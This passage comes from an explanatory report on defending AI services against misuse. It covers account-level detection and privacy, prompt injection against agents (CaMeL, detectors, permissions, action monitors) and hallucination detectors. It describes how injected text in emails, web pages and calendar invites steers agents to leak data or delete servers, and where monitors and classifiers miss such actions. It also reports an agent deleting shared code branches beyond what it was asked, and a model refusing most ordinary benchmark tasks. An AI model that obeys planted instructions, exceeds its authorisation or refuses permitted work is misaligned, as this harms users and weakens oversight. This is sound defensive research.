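| A pace that suggests automation | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4.6% |
| A temporary phone number at sign-up | 25% | 5% | 5 | 19% |

The prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The five ratios multiply to 2,400, so the final odds are 2,400 to 9,999, or a probability of about 19%. No single sign would justify action, but together they make the account nearly 2,000 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one.

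This calculation is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. For example, ordinary accounts with refused requests must be no more likely than other ordinary accounts to ask about software flaws. That is implausible, because security professionals ask about flaws, get refused and rephrase their requests. If the signs were independent, only 0.075% of ordinary accounts would show all three of these signs (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.05). If the true share is 1.5%, and the share among malicious accounts stays at 9% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3), the three signs have a combined ratio of 6 instead of 120, and the final probability is 1.2% instead of 19%.

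In a service with a million accounts, 100 would be malicious, and about one of those would show all five signs. If the signs were independent, about 4 innocent accounts would show all five too. Because the signs overlap, about 75 would, most of them belonging to people who defend computer systems. Waiting for all five signs would also miss about 99 of the 100 malicious accounts, so a service has to act on less evidence and accept more false alarms. These false alarms are a strong reason to use such scores to choose accounts for review, not to decide on bans.

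### Finding patterns across accounts

Scoring each account separately misses groups of accounts that look ordinary individually. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a five-step system that Anthropic uses to find patterns across many conversations without specifying in advance what to look for.

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for example by its task, and leaves out private details.
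2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into k groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of k central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad topic to a specific task.

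Clio identified the correct category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to obtain sexual role-play. An attacker who spreads similar requests over several accounts may therefore still be detected, because the requests can form a visible group. The pattern would be weaker if each account were given a different part of the task.

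Clio can also reveal errors in other defences. Anthropic compared its classifiers' flags with a language model's ratings of the same groups of conversations. It found that the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of explicit text.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case, such as one person planning an attack. Tamkin and colleagues also note that it cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent. In 2024, Anthropic did not automatically act against accounts based on Clio's groups of conversations alone.

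### From a flag to a ban

A provider can respond to a suspicious account in steps. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers, describes marking users as high-risk after repeated blocked requests, then warning them, temporarily reducing their access or banning them. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period, does not depend on judging intent. It slows down attackers who need many attempts, but also honest heavy users.

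OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get a more thorough automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, with limited access to user information. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's repost of the statement.

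A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may have thousands of users behind one account. Banning that account for one person's misuse would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore lets businesses attach an end-user identifier to each request, so it can act against that person alone. The company still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because it may flag valuable defensive work.

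OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal boundary, which the company turns on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the model normally gives. The training changed the model's weights, but choosing the boundary for each account is a deployment defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and gave the monitors more context for high-risk users. It does not report how many accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk or how often the assessment is wrong.

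Threat reports provide some evidence that providers can act against accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign whose operators had divided their intrusions into many plausible requests. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic responded partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse covers other operations the company disrupted, including the network of fake dating apps. These reports show that providers catch some divided tasks, although often after the models have helped. They cover only the operations that the companies found, so they provide no basis for estimating how many were missed.

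### Access for vetted users

Verifying who a user is can help when account history doesn't help much, as when a new user asks for something that both attackers and defenders need. In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask the same question about exploiting a software flaw, and 10 of them have bad intent. If a verification process accepts 90% of the honest users and 5% of the malicious ones, it will accept 891 honest users and, on average, 0.5 malicious ones.

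| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Accepted | 891 | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| Not accepted | 99 | 9.5 | 8.8% |

The provider can now answer the accepted group at much lower risk. But the malicious share of the other group has risen almost ninefold, which strengthens the case for refusing them, even though about ten in eleven are honest. Vetting therefore helps most honest users but leaves those who fail it worse off.

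OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a programme for security work in which individuals can verify their identity and organisations can apply for their teams. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* reports an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. With standard access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved building a working demonstration of a software flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted users. On authorised simulations of attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The difference indicates how much legitimate work the standard safeguards block and how much an attacker could gain from a vetted account.

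OpenAI lists compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope among its risks, so it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and keeps monitoring vetted users. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's scheme for vetted security users is called the Cyber Verification Program.

These programmes exclude some legitimate users by design. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, and its cybersecurity programme restricts access in places the company considers high-risk, so defenders can have less access because of where they are. Being refused access becomes a larger disadvantage as models become more useful for finding and fixing flaws.

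### Privacy and data retention

All account-level detection requires the provider to keep and analyse what people write, including what they tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. To limit the exposure of this material, Clio's models leave out private details, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries.

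When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Otherwise, it could not identify offenders. Users' privacy then depends on Anthropic's internal rules, which allow only a small number of authorised staff to view the results.

The privacy protections in ordinary use can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to make its summaries reveal details from another user's conversation. The targets were synthetic medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The attack succeeded less often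 when Clio analysed more conversations, such as 100,000. An automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described possible improvements. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study usage data through the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. Anthropic reported that an external audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider outsiders who both add conversations and read the published results, which the pilot makes easier. An attack on the live service might require adding very many conversations, and nobody has demonstrated one. But the experiment is good evidence that combining several imperfect privacy filters does not guarantee privacy. Some similar systems offer formal guarantees, though Tamkin and colleagues thought these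 were hard to apply to detailed written summaries.

Customers can avoid much of this exposure by paying for a service that does not store their data, but the provider then lacks the history it needs to detect misuse. Anthropic excludes some trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio's safety investigations. OpenAI describes a related gap in its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Some requests from business software have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot link them to each other.

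## Limiting what agents can be made to do

An account's history helps a provider find users who intend harm, but not when the attacker is a stranger who has emailed an honest user. This situation arises with agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task through a series of tool calls, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running a command.

As with the CV that misled the recruiter's model, the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls this the "original sin" of language models and knows of no reliable way to make a model keep the two apart. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent that follows one can make a payment or delete a file. The harmful action may also look ordinary,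 because an email sending out a contract can be identical whether the user asked for it or a stranger did so to steal the contract.

### How prompt injection differs from a jailbreak

*A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the US standards agency NIST distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who carries out the attack. NIST calls attacks by the user "direct" prompt injection and attacks planted in outside material "indirect" prompt injection, so figures for "prompt injection" from different sources may not measure the same thing.

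| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who controls text that the agent reads |
| Usual victim | Other people | The user, or the user's employer or contacts |
| The user's request | May be the attack itself | Shows what the agent should be doing |
| Asking the user to confirm | Pointless | Can stop the attack |

Agents can also overstep without being attacked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a project's code) from a shared server. A filter on incoming text could not have prevented this, because nobody had planted malicious instructions. A check on the agent's actions can prevent harm from both attacks and mistakes.

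### Detecting and marking untrusted text

The simplest defences try to help the model tell data from instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Spotlighting labels or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise its origin more easily, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after that text. Both depend on the model responding to these cues as intended.

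A service can also run a classifier or probe on every tool result before the model processes it. If the detector finds a likely injection, the software can remove the text, stop the task or add a warning. Claude Code adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and follow the user's request. A false alarm then does less damage than if the software had deleted the text.

Stricter use of a detector can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence, tested a detector called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent's model. Without the detector, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard cut this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Ordinary documents often contain instructions, such as a request on a bill to pay by Friday, which may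 explain part of the loss. With PIGuard in use, the benchmark's adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did without it.

Willison objects that even a very accurate detector is inadequate, because in application security "99% is a failing grade". If an attacker sends the same email to 100,000 people whose agents use a detector that catches 99% of injections, about 1,000 copies get through. The attacker can also revise the email until it passes.

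A filter can be harder to fool if it doesn't have to read the suspicious text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* (2026) describes Prismata, a University of California, Berkeley filter for web agents. For each button, link or form field, a model reads only the layout elements that lead to it from the top of the page, then decides whether that control belongs to the user's task. The site's developers write nearly all of these elements. Only about 1.2% of more than 90,000 samples of text from outsiders lay on a path to something the agent could click or fill in. When a path passes a heading such as "Reviews", the software removes everything below that heading or makes it read-only.

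In tests with planted pop-ups, Prismata cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent clicked a planted link or filled in a planted form. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Prismata stops instructions injected into text that the agent has to read, such as the reviews it is comparing.

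### A trusted plan and a quarantined reader

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats all outside text as potentially malicious and limits what that text can affect. It doesn't try to recognise which text is malicious. The design builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

In the paper's main example, which Willison retells, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles this in five steps.

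1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
3. A second model, the quarantined reader, extracts the name and the address from the notes. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to have a fixed form, such as an email address.
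4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter labels it untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. One rule might allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other.

Suppose the notes contain an outsider's instruction to forward all the user's files. The instruction may mislead the quarantined reader, but that model can't call any tools, and the program contains no step that forwards files. The planning model can't add one because it never processes the notes.

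The outsider could instead plant a false address for Bob. The reader would return it, and the program would run as planned but email the document to the outsider. Willison's original proposal had this flaw. CaMeL labels the false address "untrusted", so the rule on recipients stops the email until the user approves it.

An attacker could also plant a false document name so that Bob receives a list of salaries. The rule on recipients allows this if Bob is a trusted contact. Blocking it requires another rule, written in advance, about who may read the salary list.

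### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining an agent's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The guarantee covers attacks not yet invented, because it depends on what information the planning model receives, not on how well any model recognises an attack. The rules on data provide a separate guarantee, which depends on the quality of the rules and the labels.

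Neither guarantee makes the result correct. A sentence planted in a report can still make the agent's summary of it false. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that a hidden instruction may even reappear in the summary and mislead the reader. They also note that CaMeL assumes the user's message is harmless, an assumption that fails if someone tricks the user into pasting a malicious prompt.

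Untrusted text can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the program pays an invoice when the reader reports it overdue, a planted sentence can cause the payment. Researchers call this branch steering. It can trigger any step already in the program but can't add new ones.

Information can also leak indirectly. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a program reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times, so anyone with the page's access log can learn the number by counting the requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw in the interpreter itself, which can leave a value labelled "trusted" even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

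They also found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In their test, a coordinating agent obtained data on job applicants from a database agent, summarised it and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database didn't affect the first two agents' plans, but the coordinating agent's program included it with the summary in the request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent also emailed the data to an outside address. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, puts outside text in separate variables that the receiving agent's planner can't read.

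### Results on AgentDojo and the tasks lost

AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark that tests how well agents withstand prompt injection. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), it has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. Tallam and Miller report that an agent using the CaMeL defence completed 67% of the tasks in 2025. They give no figure for an undefended agent, so their result doesn't show how much the defence reduced task completion.

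Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in completed tasks using newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases per model. Dividing the tools changed each undefended model's success on ordinary tasks by at most 5.2 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the relative loss in completed tasks.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Share of completed tasks lost |
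|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 52% |

All the attacks that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL stopped them, but it also raised the share of tasks lost to 24% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for GPT-4.1. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack, so its loss may be overstated. On the other 45 tasks, the model completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

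On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Adding the defence reduced the number of tasks it completed by 15% and brought no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks may be weaker than adaptive ones, and large-scale red-teaming has found successful injections against every frontier model it covered.

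The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules on data, so these losses come from having to plan in advance. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists, and often only the output shows that another step is needed. Some requests can't work at all under this design. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email, the planner can't write the program because it can't read the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 41 defences, finds that most of them can't support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads.

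Planning ahead is harder still for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write branches for what might appear on the screen. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The paper reports that the adapted system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the defended version solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. With only one attempt, it solved 31 (28%), which is closer to what a user would experience.

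Rules on data are also hard to apply here, because a click at certain coordinates might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could steer the agent to another website. They tried two ways of cross-checking the reader's reports about the screen, but attacks got past both.

### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

An operator can also limit the damage without separating the two kinds of text, by giving an agent only the access its task requires. This is called the principle of least privilege. An agent looking for a plumber's invoice has to search the mailbox but doesn't need permission to delete anything.

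Browser agents often have far more access than one task needs. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent that works inside the user's logged-in accounts can read all of them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with such agents in early 2026. In four, an injection on one page could make the agent expose data from other sites.

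A sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the computer or network. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. As Tallam and Miller point out, an agent allowed to send email can still send confidential data to the wrong person.

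Users stop reading permission requests when an agent asks before each action. This weakens what seems the most direct check, since the user knows what they wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a controlled study, the company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline within a session is consistent with people tiring of the requests.

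Many users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Asking users for approval less often might help. Tallam and Miller propose letting read-only actions run after a basic check, asking for a light confirmation when untrusted values would change the user's own files, and requiring strict approval for irreversible or external actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although many may have rejected plans because they were poor rather than dangerous.

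### Monitors that judge each action

A monitor can check an agent's actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits within the project usually go ahead without a check. Most other actions first go to a classifier that can block them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. This borrows something from CaMeL's separation, but a model still makes the decision. The classifier also loses useful context. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it.

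The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second, which is slower and uses a chain of thought, reviews whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. In a task with 40 such calls, assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%, compared with 97% for the first stage alone. The agent can therefore continue after a block by looking for a safer route, and the software consults the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

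In the same tests, auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The tests included only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Content classifiers like Llama Guard are poorly suited to monitoring agents, because a harmful action often contains no harmful words. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) compared them with monitors built for agents on five benchmarks with 4,033 recorded tasks. It counted a violation as missed if the monitor did not intervene while the harm could still be prevented. Llama Guard 3 missed 47.0% of violations and Qwen3Guard missed 75.6%.

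| Monitor | Violations missed | Safe tasks never interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75.6% | 48.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 47.0% | 80.9% |
| StepSafe 4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe 8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted as a monitor | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a monitor | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 4.7% | 34.7% |

ShieldAgent misses few violations because it interrupts about two thirds of safe tasks. Among the open-weight monitors, StepSafe, which Gu and colleagues trained, has the best balance between missed violations and false interruptions. Claude Sonnet 5, a proprietary model that needs no special training for the job, misses about as many violations as the larger StepSafe model and makes fewer than half as many false interruptions.

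These figures count any intervention before the harm as a success, but its timing also matters. Suppose an agent prepares a payroll report by opening staff records, calculating totals and emailing the result. If a planted instruction changes the recipient to an outsider, the harm occurs when the email is sent. A monitor that stops the agent when it opens the records would also block every legitimate payroll report, while one that raises the alarm after the email is sent would be too late to prevent the harm, because the email can't be taken back.

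To train StepSafe's monitor, the team marked three steps in each unsafe task, namely the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules and the last step where stopping still prevents the harm. Before each action, the monitor chooses to continue, ask the user or stop. The training rewards continuing before the risk is visible and penalises it afterwards. Asking is rewarded most while a question can still resolve the doubt. At the last step where the harm is preventable, only stopping is rewarded.

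Gu and colleagues measured timing on 1,260 unsafe tasks with at least one action before the harmful step. The monitor's 8B version first intervened at the harmful step in 29.3% of them, compared with 22.1% for the next best open-weight monitor. It missed 10.9% and intervened early in about 60%. Some early interventions are reasonable, because the risk may already be visible, but others stop work that had nothing to do with the harm. The monitor judged recordings, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done after a block.

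### Evidence from coding and browser agents in use

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most other Claude apps would follow. The company's evidence suggests that the monitor works better than manual approval by users. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

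BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable stress test with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 128 scenarios with varied prompts, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of legitimate ones. This account is second-hand but fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier struggles most to determine what the user has agreed to.

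Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection attacks in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% without it. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to either product.

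Without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. Most of their resistance came from the models themselves, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Auto mode made a clearer difference in browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, compared with 3.7% with it off. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt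 injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate.

Researchers who attack finished products report worse results. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that in August the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser agents from Perplexity, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Text planted in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts made agents send phishing emails or delete cloud servers, and in one case gave the attackers control of the whole computer. Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or didn't consider them worth fixing.

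These demonstrations are consistent with the low rates, because a demonstration needs only one success and the researchers could keep adjusting their attack until it worked. They show that a product that reads text from anyone can have serious flaws despite a rate near zero on 129 scenarios.

### Whether only hard separation can be trusted

The argument for relying only on designs like CaMeL is that every other defence has a success rate measured on past attacks, and attackers can try new ones. AutoDojo's results against PIGuard support this argument. The scale of agent use also supports it, because an injection that works once in 1,000 attempts can still be profitable if it costs nothing to send.

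The usual objection to hard separation is that it makes agents much less useful, and the measured losses are large. The number of Claude Code users who skip permission checks also suggests that many users would switch separation off and lose its protection. This objection is becoming weaker for tasks with well-defined tools, where GPT-4.1 lost half of its completed tasks and the stronger GPT-5.5 lost 15%. But stronger models also resist more attacks without separation, so its measured benefit is shrinking too.

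The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. AutoDojo grouped its banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks and 13.9% on fully specified ones. A planner can write a program in advance for a fully specified task, such as paying a given amount to a given account, but not for a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox. Hard separation is therefore easiest to apply to fully specified tasks and often impossible for the most open ones, where injections succeed most often.

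This is a reason not to require full separation for every agent, but it doesn't make detection adequate for the open tasks. An operator can instead restrict what an agent on an open task can do. For example, the agent might read the whole inbox and draft replies, but any payment would have to go through a fixed program with an approved list of recipients.

Partial separation is another option. In the map-reduce pattern Willison describes, a separate sub-agent reads each file and may only answer whether the file is relevant. An injected instruction can cause its own file to be wrongly included or left out, but it can't affect how the system judges the others. If the system later passes the text of the selected files to an agent with tools, any injected instructions in those files go with it, so that step also needs protection.

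## Detecting false answers and users at risk

A model can harm ordinary users by giving them false information or by responding badly when they are in distress. No attacker is trying to evade the detector in these cases, and the harder problem is deciding what to do after detection. Withholding instructions for a weapon prevents the harm, but withholding a false answer leaves the user's question unanswered, and ending a conversation with a suicidal person may increase the danger.

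### Semantic entropy

Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. Some hallucinations are close to guesses, so the model's answer changes each time someone asks the same question. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much these answers disagree. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, computes it in four steps.

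1. The model answers the same question K times, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the answers in pairs.
3. The software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. It calculates the share p(k) of answers in each group k, and from these shares the entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) · ln p(k)

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the service samples ten answers. Seven of them mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1923. The entropy is then

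H = −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

where the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. "It opened in 1932" and "The opening year was 1932" fall into one group, whereas a measure based on exact wording would treat them as disagreement.

*OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally. Weighting requires access to the model's probabilities, while counting works with any chatbot. For longer answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time. It samples 25 answers and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

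### Errors that do not vary

If the bridge opened in 1934 but the model answers 1932 all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten answers were correct. *HalluScan* interprets low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, but low entropy shows only that the model's answers are consistent. Sampling a hundred answers would not help, because semantic entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, not on when the bridge opened.

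Rewording the question exposes some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes between errors that disappear when the question is reworded and errors that recur under every phrasing. Confusingly, it calls the recurring kind "confabulation", a word Farquhar and colleagues used for arbitrary errors, which semantic entropy can detect. A service could sample answers to several versions of a question, but it would still miss the recurring errors.

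High entropy can also be a false alarm. A model asked to name a city in France might give ten different correct answers and score 2.30.

### Confidence, probes and sources

Token confidence, the alternative that needs the least compute, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and adjusts for length. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216, and its cube root gives a confidence of 0.6. A probe checks the model's activations for a pattern that accompanies false answers. Source checking compares the answer with external documents.

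| Method | Extra work for each answer | Can it catch an error the model always repeats? |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Almost none | Only if the model gives the wrong answer a low probability |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Nine more answers and up to 45 comparisons | No |
| Probe | A few operations per activation | Possibly, if its training examples include such errors |
| Source checking | A search and a second model | Yes, if a source contains the right fact |

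*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with token confidence on seven open-weight models, using 500 trivia questions. AUROC here measures how well each detector ranks wrong answers as more suspect than right ones.

| Model | Weights | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
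| Pythia | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Token confidence beat the probe on every model with 410 million weights or more, even though the researchers used each probe's best result from five positions in the text. The largest gap is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 in its detailed results. Trivia also suits token confidence, because the answers are short and allow few wordings. A long answer can contain one false date among hundreds of highly probable tokens. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer probes for long texts, which need less computation than repeated sampling.

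Probes can also run before the model has written anything, but their AUROC for the four largest models was then only between 0.60 and 0.66. A probe that weak could reasonably trigger a search for sources, since an unnecessary search does little harm, but its output would be a poor reason to refuse a question.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

A probe can look for a direction in a model's activations that separates false answers from true ones. Roy and colleagues tested whether steering along that direction would correct false answers. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and none of the originally wrong answers became correct.

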